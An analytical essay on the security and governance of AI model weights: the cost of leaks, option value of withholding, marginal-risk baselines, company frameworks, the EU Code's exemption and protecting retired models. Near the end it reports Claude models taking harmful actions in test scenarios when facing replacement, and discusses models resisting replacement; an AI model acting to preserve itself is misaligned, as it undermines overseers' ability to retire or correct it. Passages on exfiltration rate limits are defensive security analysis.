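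Defenders might gain more from a leak than this suggests. Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that keeping a model closed can hold back defenders more than the most capable attackers, who may steal the weights, copy a hosted model's abilities or use a foreign equivalent. In the simplest version of the argument, each group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ. After t years, a group has one with probability 1 − e^(−λt), so immediate release adds only e^(−λt) of the model's full usefulness. At Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, release would add 39 per cent of that usefulness for the attackers after one year and 50 per cent for the defenders. But people with few resources, who matter most when a leaked model helps amateurs make weapons, hardly ever find a substitute by themselves, so they gain almost all of it.

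Commey also compares four ways of handling a dangerous model by a single score that combines benefits and harms. Under his starting assumptions, giving selected defenders the model first and publishing it later scores best, at −1.07, followed by publishing at once with safeguards (−1.11), keeping the model under the developer's control (−1.46) and publishing at once with minimal restrictions (−1.96). A leak is closest to the last option, since a thief can strip the safeguards and share the result, but it would probably score lower still because legitimate users benefit less. When Commey varied thirteen of the assumptions over 2,048 combinations, publishing at once with minimal restrictions scored best in 6.8 per cent of them. This share, which is not the probability that it is the best policy, ranged from 0.5 to 10.6 per cent depending on how widely he let the assumptions vary.

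### What a developer loses when it can no longer choose

A developer can publish a closed model later but can't undo its publication. Economists worked out in the 1970s how to value this kind of asymmetry. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) deals with choices such as whether to develop wild land. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) uses the example of a motorway around Paris that would destroy public forest. If the planners wait, they may learn more about what the forest is worth, but anything they learn after building the road comes too late to save it.

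Suppose that publishing a model's weights would bring benefits worth 10, and that there is a one in two chance that it would also cause harm worth 16. The average result of publishing now is

10 − 0.5 × 16 = 2.

This is above zero, so a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits says to publish. But suppose the developer can first find out whether the model is dangerous. If it is, the developer keeps it closed and gets nothing. If it isn't, the developer publishes it and gets 10. The average result is then

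0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

The difference of 3 is the value of keeping the choice open. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general rule. If V is the net value of publishing, the option is worth

E[max(V, 0)] − max(E[V], 0),

where E means the average over what might turn out to be true. The first term decides after learning and then averages, and the second averages first and then decides. The result is never negative, and it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. Henry proved the practical consequence: decision makers who replace uncertain values with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have done exactly that.

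After a leak, the developer can no longer choose whether to publish the model. In the example, the value of the position falls from 5 to 2, a loss of 3, even if the leaked model would have been worth publishing on average. This is the mildest case because it assumes that a leak brings all the benefits of openness. If it brought only 30 per cent of them and all of the harm, the result would be 3 − 8 = −5, a loss of 10 from the original 5.

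The value of waiting depends on how much the developer can learn. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, telling Canadian members of parliament in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Suppose a dangerous model passes the developer's tests with probability q, and the developer publishes every model that passes. Publishing a dangerous one yields 10 − 16 = −6, so the average result of testing first is

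0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × q × (−6) = 5 − 3q.

If the tests miss one dangerous model in four, the value of testing before publishing is 4.25, still more than double the value of publishing immediately. If they catch nothing, it falls to 2, the same as publishing immediately, so the option to wait is worthless. The same applies in any field. OECD's *Quasi-option value* states that delay gains nothing if the uncertainty can't be resolved.

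The example has so far ignored the losses from waiting. Suppose it takes a year to find out whether the model is safe, and the delay reduces both the benefits and the harm by 20 per cent. Testing first is then worth 4, while waiting a year and publishing without learning anything is worth 1.6. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, uses this setting to separate two quantities that Fisher had treated as equivalent. Learning is worth 4 − 1.6 = 2.4 to a developer that has already decided to wait. Waiting to test is worth 4 − 2 = 2 more than publishing now, and a fully beneficial leak would take away this amount. Publishing now becomes the better choice only when the delay reduces the benefits by more than 60 per cent.

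Delay can itself cause harm. The OECD gives the example of global warming, where damage builds up while governments wait for better evidence. Similarly, while a developer is still testing an AI model, defenders can't use it to fix software. Giving selected defenders early access avoids part of this harm and still lets the developer choose whether to release the model. Z.ai did something similar on a small scale with GLM-5.3, and Anthropic has said that it supports open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", according to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. A leak would damage this approach most if the model hadn't yet been tested, because the developer would lose that choice before learning anything from the tests.

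The option value lost in a leak also depends on how irreversible the leak is. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on how far an effect would fade without intervention and how far people could undo it. Nobody can recall leaked weights, but their effect fades if other companies publish equally capable models. The Astral Codex Ten essay reports that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If that is right, securing a hacking model preserves at most about a year of choice over whether to release it. For a model that could help cause a pandemic, the choice might last longer, and a wrong decision would do far more harm.

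There is little evidence that option value changes real decisions. The OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica which found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered much less than estimating the ordinary values correctly, such as what the forest is worth to people in other countries. The same may be true of AI models. If so, a developer that underestimates the harm by a factor of ten would make a worse mistake than one that ignores the value of waiting.

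### Discounting and the choice of an end date

All the totals so far count a death in year 30 the same as a death in year 1. Economists usually give future costs less weight by multiplying a cost t years away by e^(−ρt), where ρ is the discount rate. In the constant version of the pandemic example, the leak causes 30,000 expected deaths a year. With a positive discount rate, even an endless series of such years has a finite total:

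30,000 ÷ ρ.

If the hazard also shrinks by a constant proportion, its rate of decline is added to ρ. A hazard that halves every five years declines at a rate of ln 2 ÷ 5, or about 13.9 per cent a year.

| Discount rate | Expected deaths, constant hazard, no end date | Expected deaths, hazard halving every five years, no end date |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | no limit | 216,000 |
| 1% | 3,000,000 | 202,000 |
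| 3% | 1,000,000 | 178,000 |
| 35% | 86,000 | 61,000 |

Commey's model uses an illustrative discount rate of 35 per cent a year, which looks absurd for a question about lives because it makes a death ten years from now count for 3 per cent of a death today. At that rate, a constant hazard with no end date has about the same weight as three undiscounted years of it. A reader who took his rankings at face value would be accepting that a permanent floor is barely worse than a temporary one. He partly allows for this by adding a separate one-time penalty for releases that nobody can recall. He reserves it for losses that the yearly figures don't represent, which is sensible because adding a penalty for irreversibility to thirty years of hazard could count the same harm twice.

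The usual reason for discounting is that money invested today will be worth more later. That applies to the cost of defences, but it doesn't make a death in 2056 matter less than one in 2027. A better reason for giving distant years less weight is that the threat might end. Greenblatt thinks the danger would disappear at some much higher level of biodefence technology. If there were a 3 per cent chance of that each year, the expected total from a constant hazard would be 1 million deaths, the same as with a 3 per cent discount rate. But an analyst who has already assumed that better defences will shrink the hazard shouldn't also discount for them.

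Choosing an end date is a cruder kind of discounting. Adding up to T = 30 gives year 30 full weight and year 31 none. If the hazard halves every five years, this hardly matters, because the years after 30 add only about 3,000 expected deaths. If the hazard is constant, each further decade adds 300,000, so the total depends mostly on T. A very long T would then also assume that the chance of a successful attack with a 2026 model will be the same in 2126, which nobody can know, given how much medicine and laboratory equipment will have changed.

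A short T creates a different problem, because it leaves out most of the benefit of lasting defences. Over five years, the constant hazard leads to 150,000 expected deaths and the halving one to 108,000, so the defences save about 42,000 lives. Over thirty years they save about 687,000. A government that looks only as far as the next election would count less than a tenth of the lives they save over thirty years.

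## Which baseline companies and regulators measure a model against

In the earlier pandemic example, a leaked model raised the yearly chance of a disaster from 0.05 to 0.15 per cent. Suppose another company later wants to release a model with exactly the same capability. The new model adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk compared with a world without AI, but nothing compared with the world after the leak, because a misuser could use the leaked model instead. Both answers are correct, but a regulator who relied on the first might stop the release, while one who relied on the second would allow it.

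Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what people can already do by other means. Estimates of it differ in their baseline, the situation the assessor compares the model with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a paper from a workshop at the 2025 ICML machine-learning conference, calls a world without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023, a "pre-AI" baseline. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Only the post-AI baseline changes when something more dangerous becomes available.

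Let h(c) be the yearly hazard when the best model a misuser can get has capability c, and let c₀ stand for the world before modern AI. If a new model would give misusers capability M, its marginal risk is

h(M) − h(c₀) against the fixed baseline, and

h(max(F(t), M)) − h(F(t)) against the moving one.

The second expression is zero whenever M is no higher than the floor, F(t). After a leak, it therefore gives a marginal risk of zero to every later model no more capable than the leaked one, however many years have passed. In the GPT-5 example, an assessor using the moving baseline would have given Kimi K2.5 a marginal risk of zero, even though that model raised the open baseline.

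*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a fixed baseline. Its risk modellers first estimate each step of an attack without language models, mostly from historical frequencies and past cases, and then estimate how much a model changes it. This works for crimes that existed before AI, but less well for loss of control of an AI system, which has no comparable precedent.

### How small increases add up

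Suppose the hazard starts at 0.05 per cent a year and a regulator allows any release that raises the current hazard by no more than 10 per cent. Ten releases in a row use the full allowance. The hazard is then

0.05 × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 0.13 per cent,

which is 2.6 times the starting level.

| Release | Hazard afterwards, per year | Increase over the previous level | Increase over the starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
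| 1 | 0.055% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.073% | 10% | 46% |
| 5 | 0.081% | 10% | 61% |
| 10 | 0.130% | 10% | 159% |

A limit of 50 per cent above the starting level would have stopped the fifth release. The moving rule never stops a release, and the increases it allows keep growing. The tenth release adds more than twice as many percentage points as the first, because it adds 10 per cent of a larger number. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms for a similar reason, since 5 per cent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5 per cent more from shark attacks. An absolute allowance of 0.005 points per release would slow the growth here, but ten releases would still double the hazard.

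A developer can also get around a limit on each release by releasing models in smaller steps. A model that raises the hazard by 21 per cent breaks the 10 per cent limit, but the developer could release a halfway version first and pass twice. The essay *marginal risk is bs*, posted on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection and adds that the problem gets worse with more companies. If ten companies each add 1 per cent a month, the hazard grows by about 10 per cent a month and is about 3.3 times as high after a year. A limit on the yearly increase from all companies together would prevent this, but someone would have to track the total.

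Increases this small are also almost impossible to measure. The laboratory trial with novices was too small to reliably detect even a doubling in the odds of success, and detecting a 10 per cent rise would need a far larger trial. An assessor who treats "no significant difference from existing models" as "no added risk" could approve all ten releases without making an obvious mistake on any of them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with existing ones can be useful, but warns that relying on such comparisons could make total risk grow exponentially. It rejects deciding open-weight releases by comparison with earlier open-weight releases.

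Real hazards may grow more slowly than in the table. The hazards from equally capable models overlap, since an attacker needs only one of them, and defences may improve between releases. But a leak can raise the hazard more in a day than ten approved releases would. In the pandemic example the hazard triples at once, and under the moving rule the next 10 per cent increase is measured from 0.15 per cent.

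### Two leaks in the same month

Suppose two companies, A and B, lose equally capable models in the same month. Either leak alone would have raised the hazard from 0.05 to 0.15 per cent. Together they also raise it to 0.15 per cent, because the models do the same things. Each company can truthfully say that its leak added nothing, given the other one, but the two leaks together caused the whole rise of 0.1 percentage points.

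| Rule for sharing the responsibility | Company A | Company B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each leak added, given the other | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whoever leaked first takes it all (here A) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Equal shares | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| What each leak would have done alone | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Assigning responsibility by the order of the leaks gives the right total, but a few hours could decide how much each company answers for, and investigators may not know which model reached criminals first. Equal shares are an example of the Shapley value, a game theory method that averages what each party adds across every possible order of arrival. If the models are unequal, it gives the more dangerous one a larger share. But a company's share shrinks as more companies leak models. If ten equally dangerous models leaked, each company would answer for 0.01 points, although each had been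 as careless as a company whose model was the only one to leak.

Attributing to each company the harm its leak would have done alone counts the same harm twice, so it's useless for forecasting deaths. It is a better guide to whether a company failed in its duty. Some courts reason this way, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a 2025 policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The brief gives the example of a hypothetical worker at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. No single mine could have prevented the illness by protecting him, yet in some jurisdictions a court would hold all five liable. Whether courts would apply this reasoning to AI companies is untested.

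The excuse that a rival will leak anyway is much weaker before anything has leaked. If B's model has a 20 per cent chance of leaking, preventing A's leak has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding the full 0.1 points, or an expected 0.08 points. The excuse gets stronger with time, because at 20 per cent a year B's model has an 89 per cent chance of leaking within ten years. But even then, A's security delays the harm. The two leaks may also be linked. If both companies use the same contractor and a thief gets in through it, neither company's own precautions would be enough, and only a rule that binds both would help.

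The overlap matters most when each company's risk is large. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs* imagined three companies, each with an 80 per cent chance of building an AI that could kill everyone and only a 10 per cent chance of making it safe. The chance of disaster is 89.3 per cent with three companies and 86.4 per cent with two, so the third adds only 2.9 percentage points, though it is as reckless as the others. Dividing the total risk equally would assign each company 29.8 points. The essay's author had divided risk this way and agreed that it overstated the marginal risk.

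Models with different strengths can produce the opposite error. Suppose one leaked model is good at planning and another at virology, and that each alone adds 0.02 points but the two together add 0.10. Measured against a baseline that includes the other, each model adds 0.08. Those two figures sum to 0.16, which is more than the 0.10 the models add together.

### What companies have written

The largest developers publish safety frameworks, which set out when a model counts as dangerous and what safeguards it then needs. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with such a framework in October 2025, and found that at least six referred to risk relative to competitors' models. Those six are the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) describes their positions at the time. The table combines the two accounts.

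| Company | Comparison in its 2025 framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Uses a fixed 2023 baseline to judge how dangerous a model is before safeguards, but may lower the required safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | May lower safeguards if another developer has a model of "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | May lower security if a model is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security |
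| Meta | Treats a model as "critical" only if a threat scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | Considers uplift beyond currently available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | Considers uplift beyond public research and existing tools, such as internet search |

OpenAI attached the most conditions to its clause. It has to confirm the other developer's failure rigorously, judge that changing its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's. Anthropic promised to press the US government for regulation if it ever used its clause.

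Companies often change these frameworks. In 2023 Anthropic's policy let it loosen its rules in response to a competitor only in an "extreme emergency". By October 2024 Anthropic had widened this exception to the form in the table, and in February 2026 it replaced the whole policy. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes in such frameworks, describes a developer that had ruled out releasing models with a "high" risk and later allowed it if mitigations reduced the risk far enough. Google DeepMind moved slightly the other way in September 2025, when it deleted a sentence saying that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar rules.

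The companies seem to have been thinking of careless competitors, and their wording doesn't always clearly cover a stolen model. Under Microsoft's wording, a leaked model clearly counts as an available tool. Under Meta's, a later model of equal capability could almost never be rated critical, because the attack would already be possible with the leaked one. Google DeepMind's phrase "publicly available models" would probably cover a leak too. OpenAI's clause is harder to apply, because the original developer may have had excellent safeguards that the thief then removed.

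*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that a baseline may or may not include a company's own systems. If it does, a company could cite the leak of its own model as a reason to weaken the safeguards on the next one.

OpenAI applied both kinds of test when it published gpt-oss. It judged versions that its researchers had deliberately made more dangerous against its own "High" threshold, which doesn't depend on other companies' models. It also compared them with existing open models and concluded that publishing gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The comparison would have come out the same if one of those open models had been stolen.

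In the framework they co-wrote with Z.ai, Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive tests for open releases that exceed the closed frontier and lighter checks for those well below it. By that rule, an open model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would have needed the most thorough review in April 2026 but might need only a light one in 2028, although it could still break into any unpatched computer. The framework's red lines limit this problem because they don't move with the market. Tse and colleagues also warn that small increases can compound across releases that each look acceptable, and ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

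### The case for a moving baseline

The Frontier Model Forum argues that a fixed baseline could handicap a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and that a company might be unable to keep to it without common standards. A baseline frozen in 2023 also ignores changes in the threat that have nothing to do with AI, such as cheaper laboratory equipment. Suppose a company keeps strict biology filters on its hosted model while an equally capable leaked model circulates freely. The company then spends money on filters that turn away students and drug researchers but protect hardly anyone, because an attacker can use the leaked model instead.

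Williams and colleagues set out three conditions for this argument to hold: attackers must know that the other model exists, be able to switch to it easily and gain nothing by using both. Most attackers would have heard of a famous leak, but switching is harder because a very large model needs expensive hardware. Suppose that 100 amateurs want help with a weapon and only 20 could run the leaked model or find somebody to run it for them. Weaker filters on an ordinary chatbot would still help the other 80. A biologically capable model helps amateurs most, so a company that treats the leaked model as available to everyone would badly underestimate the effect of weakening its own safeguards.

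A company also has to know how its model compares with the alternatives. Competitors' hosted models are hard to assess because companies keep many of their safeguards secret. A leaked model is easier to assess in one way, since anyone with the weights can test it directly. But good tests are rare even for models that developers publish deliberately. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the paper's main proposals for evaluating such models, and most met none.

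Other industries also have moving baselines, but they normally move towards safety. A French principle in transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the best existing ones, so each improvement raises the standard for the next system. AI companies' clauses instead compare a model with the least protected alternative, so after a leak the standard would depend on what had been stolen. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

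*marginal risk is bs* compares AI companies to a laboratory with a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic, and argues that a second, equally careless laboratory would not excuse the first. The comparison works for risks that add up, because two such laboratories would start pandemics about twice as often as one. It is weaker for two identical models with public weights, where the second may add no risk. But a company deciding whether to weaken a hosted model's filters is seldom in that position, because some of its customers could not use the leaked model.

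A company can also include models that don't exist yet in its baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if each company allows for the risk it expects from its competitors, all of them may behave recklessly, partly because each expects the others to. Unlike a leak that has already happened, a predicted leak is a forecast by a company that benefits from believing it.

The workshop paper on baselines found that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. It recommends that they state their baseline, disclose more about the factors behind the risk and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Reporting both numbers, 0.1 points and zero in the opening example, would take little work. A company can see from the zero that its own safeguards can no longer achieve much alone, and a government can see from the 0.1 how much extra danger its defences, such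 as DNA screening, have to deal with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that without a shared baseline, total risk could rise across the industry undetected.

### The exemption in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act, includes a baseline that rises as more capable models are released for download. The baseline appears in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, which covers only the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting expected it to apply to 5 to 15 companies. In Commitment 6, companies that sign the Code promise to protect their models against theft and unauthorised release. A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model whose "parameters are publicly available for download".

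The reasoning is sensible for ordinary open-weight models, because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one he can download for free. The exemption covers only security, so companies still have to assess the model's risks and put safeguards on the hosted version. Williams and colleagues, one of whom helped draft the Code as a vice-chair, think it permits comparison with open models for security but are less sure that it does for safety.

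Read literally, the exemption would count a leaked model, because a torrent makes the weights publicly available for download and the text doesn't require the developer's consent. The Code's glossary doesn't define "publicly available for download", but it does define model exfiltration, which includes theft by an outsider. The Code requires companies to report a serious breach of this kind within five days if their model is involved. It would be odd if a breach that one company must report as a serious incident released its competitors from their duty to prevent such breaches.

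The Code's rule on interpretation doesn't clearly settle whether leaked models count. Companies are to read every commitment in light of its aim, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Counting leaked models could defeat this aim, because a single theft would weaken protection everywhere. But Commitment 6 aims to keep the risk from theft acceptable, and stealing an inferior model adds little risk once a better one is freely available, however that happened. A stronger argument against counting leaks is that the Code elsewhere requires a "safe reference model" when a company wants lighter treatment because its model resembles an existing one. The existing model loses that status if there are reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, and a stolen model that could help amateurs make weapons would almost certainly fail that test. Commitment 6 has no such condition, so the drafters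 either saw no need for one or didn't think about leaks.

If leaked models count, a single leak could exempt many models at once. Suppose again that GPT-5 had leaked on its release day, and that regulators used the Epoch index to decide which models were inferior. Before the leak, only models scoring below Qwen3-235B's 145.0 would have been exempt. Afterwards, every released model scoring below GPT-5's 150.0 would have been exempt, which includes every other model on the index for the 61 days that GPT-5 led it. OpenAI's own weaker models would have been among them, so OpenAI would have had fewer models to protect after failing to protect GPT-5.

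The exemption would have less practical effect on the leading companies. They would soon have a better model than the leaked one, and the Code would still require them to protect the new model. They may well keep the old weights on the same systems. The exemption would matter more for a company slightly behind the frontier, which could have no models left that the Code requires it to protect.

The outcome also depends on how "inferior" is defined, because models are seldom worse at everything. GLM-5.3 slightly outscored Fable 5 at finding software flaws but was far behind it at writing exploits. If a model loses protection only when it is inferior in every dangerous field, Fable 5 would stay protected. If a lower overall score is enough, a model with exceptional knowledge of viruses could lose its protection, and a thief who took it would gain knowledge that no downloadable model offers.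 This is plausible because developers may have filtered biology out of a leaked or open model's training data.

A leaked model can also stop being publicly available if hosting sites remove the files and people stop sharing the torrent, leaving copies only in private collections. The exemption would presumably lapse, but a company that had relaxed its security in the meantime could not undo any theft that had already occurred.

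The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these rules, could settle most of this through guidance, since the Code tells companies to interpret it in line with the Office's guidance. The Office could tell companies to ignore leaked models, which would be simple but would sometimes make them guard weights that are useless to anyone who can download the leaked ones. A more precise rule would count a leaked model only while the public can easily download it, and would exempt another model only if it is less capable than the leaked one in every dangerous field. A model that is better at virology, for example, would still have to be protected.

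## Protecting old models that no longer earn money

A developer has a commercial reason to guard a new model's weights, because a leak would cost it sales. That reason weakens within months, as newer models lower the price customers will pay for the old one. But a leak in the third year can harm the public as much as a leak in the first.

The table uses invented figures for the developer's and the public's losses from a leak. At release, the model earns a gross profit of $500 million a month, about what Sevilla and colleagues' estimate implies for OpenAI in the months after GPT-5 came out. The profit falls to $50 million a month after one year and to nothing after three, and a public leak costs the developer a tenth of it. The public loss comes from the earlier pandemic example, in which a leak causes 30,000 expected deaths a year, or 2,500 a month, with each life valued at $1 million, the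 lowest value Greenblatt used.

| Expected loss per month from a leak | At release | One year later | Three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the developer | $50 million | $5 million | $0 |
| To the public | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |

The public loss from a leak is 50 times the developer's at release and 500 times a year later. Suppose that, one year after release, better security would cut the chance of a leak over the next twelve months from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. A leak would cost the developer at most $60 million in that period, so the improvement is worth at most 0.04 × $60 million = $2.4 million to it. The public would gain 0.04 × $30 billion = $1.2 billion, counting only one year of harm.

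The public's loss stays at $2.5 billion only until an open model catches up. If one caught up after eighteen months, the last figure in that row would be zero, and nobody would gain from guarding the old weights. The gap is therefore most worrying in fields such as virology, where open models may lag for years.

Developers have reasons besides revenue to protect an old model. A leak would embarrass them, might bring lawsuits and could reveal training methods they still use. Old weights often sit on the same systems as new ones, so one security team covers both. Thieves who want to compete commercially lose interest in an old model, but someone who wants a weapon may target whichever model is easiest to steal.

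Protection is most likely to weaken when a company moves old weights to cheaper storage or runs out of money. In a bankruptcy, an administrator may sell the weights to pay creditors.

### How strong current protection is

RAND's 2024 study of weight security rates protections by the strongest attacker they would probably stop. The team sizes and budgets in the table are the attacker's.

| Level | Attacker | Scale of the operation |
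|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | About 100 people, one year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

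On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* attributes the rating to two unnamed people and notes that Reuters could not verify it. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* reports that Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council and has examined both companies' protections, said neither was even fully at level 3. Her judgement may draw on the same assessments, so it isn't necessarily independent confirmation.

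Neither company immediately answered Reuters, but Gupta reports that Anthropic said it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem needed continued cooperation between companies and governments. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that the companies have also been recruiting from US intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies. OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA.

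Anthropic had already conceded in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that its protections for model weights have limits. According to a security blogger's commentary on the report's appendix on weights, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the protections are designed to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws in one attack. Anthropic added that no leading developer could yet stop such attackers. The protections belong to its own AI Safety Level 3 standard, which is separate from RAND's scale despite the similar name. Anthropic has applied the standard since May 2025 and says it proved feasible.

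Anthropic expects model weights to become harder to protect. It keeps adding computing sites, some with weaker security than others, and AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences are maturing. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as companies close the easier ways to misuse or copy a hosted model, for example by checking customers' identities or making distillation harder.

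The appendix lists ten controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and an allowlist of programs that can run. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten but removed those caveats from the public version, so outsiders can't tell which controls have known weaknesses.

Another of the ten limits how fast data can leave the network. A trillion-parameter model takes up 2,000 GB at two bytes per parameter. If a thief could send out only 1 MB a second without raising an alarm, copying it would take 23 days. At half a byte per parameter, it would take under six days, and copying a 100 GB model would take 28 hours. The limit therefore protects small models much less, however dangerous they are.

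Rosen said that resisting attacks by states would require isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access. These steps would slow the development of new models but be much less disruptive for a retired model, because nobody is working on it. A company at level 3 could therefore protect its old models better than its current ones.

### Keeping a retired model in service, offline or not at all

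Serving an old model exposes it the most, because the weights have to be in the memory of many servers, often in several cloud companies' data centres. If each of ten sites had a 0.2 per cent chance a year of losing a copy, the chance that at least one did would be about 2 per cent. But some customers value old models. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it for paying users within days because so many people complained. A developer that keeps an old model for a small group of customers can reduce the exposure by running it at a single well-guarded site.

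Offline storage removes most routes for a remote thief. The developer can encrypt the weights, store them on a machine with no network connection, and split the key among five custodians so that any three can rebuild it. A thief who takes the drive then gets nothing useful. If each custodian had an independent 10 per cent chance of losing their part to a thief, the chance of losing three or more would be

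10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9 per cent.

The thief would also need the drive. But the custodians' risks may be linked, especially if they work for the same company and a state agency targets all of them.

Most of the expense of keeping an old model is in guarding it, because storage is cheap. At about $20 per terabyte a month, a typical price for cloud storage, a trillion-parameter model costs $40 a month to store, which is too little to be a reason to delete it.

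Deletion ends the risk of future theft, but only if the developer finds every copy. Copies may survive in backups, in compressed versions made for testing, or with cloud partners. If the developer encrypted all of them from the start, it can destroy the keys instead of finding the files. If somebody has already stolen a copy, deletion can't help and may make things worse, because the developer can no longer run the model to find out what the thief could do with it.

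### Anthropic's promise to preserve old weights

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released, and of models it uses internally from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave four reasons. Some users value particular models, researchers can learn from past ones, and models might have morally relevant welfare or preferences, which Anthropic treated as speculative. The fourth reason was safety. Some Claude models had taken harmful actions in fictional test scenarios when they faced replacement, and Anthropic hoped that a less final form of retirement would make such behaviour less likely.

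Only some of these reasons require the weights to stay readily accessible. Users need a running model, and researchers need at least occasional access. An encrypted offline copy would be enough for the other two reasons, because Anthropic could still restore the model later.

The expected harm from keeping the promise depends on how secure the storage is and how long the model stays more dangerous than open models. The table uses the same 30,000 expected deaths for each year after a leak. It also counts any theft as a public leak, so its figures are too high if the thief keeps the weights private.

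| Chance of a leak per year | Expected deaths in 30 years if open models never catch up | Expected deaths if open models catch up after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 64,000 | 670 |
| 0.05% | 6,700 | 67 |

Promising to preserve old models adds little risk to the public if the models aren't dangerous or if open models will soon match them. But preserving a model that could help amateurs cause a pandemic could lead to thousands of expected deaths, even with storage ten times as secure. That is a lot of harm to accept for research access and an uncertain benefit to the model.

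An exception for the few most hazardous models would save most of those lives. But it would make the promise less reassuring to models, because the promise would no longer cover the most capable ones, whose resistance to replacement would be the most dangerous. Good offline storage avoids part of this conflict and is probably the better choice unless the developer doubts it can keep the copy secure.

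The promise also lasts only as long as the company does, and the weights would be most exposed if the company shut down. Anthropic could reduce this danger by naming a successor to hold them or by arranging in advance for them to be destroyed. A government with classified storage could take them, but it might also use them.

### How long the EU duty lasts

In Commitment 6 of the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), companies promise to protect a model "until its parameters are made publicly available for download or securely deleted", so retiring a model does not end this duty. The Code sets no end date for it, though companies need to keep old versions of a model's documentation for only ten years after the model goes on the market. The European Commission's safety chapter also applies risk management to a model's whole lifecycle, including development after its release.

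This rule suits old models well because it doesn't depend on what they earn. A company can end the duty by deleting the weights or publishing them, but the Code also requires it to keep the model's systemic risks acceptable, which should rule out publishing a dangerous model. Deletion is then the only way the developer can end the duty itself, although the duty also lapses once a better model is available for download. Anthropic has signed the Code, so its preservation promise commits it to guarding some models for a long time.

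The rule leaves two large gaps. Each company sets its own security goal, which must cover insiders and outsiders without state backing but not always hostile states. The Code is also voluntary, so a firm that buys a bankrupt developer's weights may never have signed it. The AI Act itself requires adequate cybersecurity for the most advanced models, but that requirement would be difficult to apply to a foreign buyer that sells nothing in Europe.

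### When a developer can relax

A developer can safely stop guarding an old model once open models match it in every hazardous field. In the earlier notation, B_d(t) must be at least C_d for every hazardous field d. Testers should fine-tune both the old model and the open models and give them good tools before comparing them. They should also require the open models to lead by a margin, since a close result could easily be wrong and the decision to relax security may be irreversible.

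Comparing an old model with an open one field by field can still miss a danger that arises when somebody combines the two. Testers can check for this by giving the same task to both models working together and to the open model alone.

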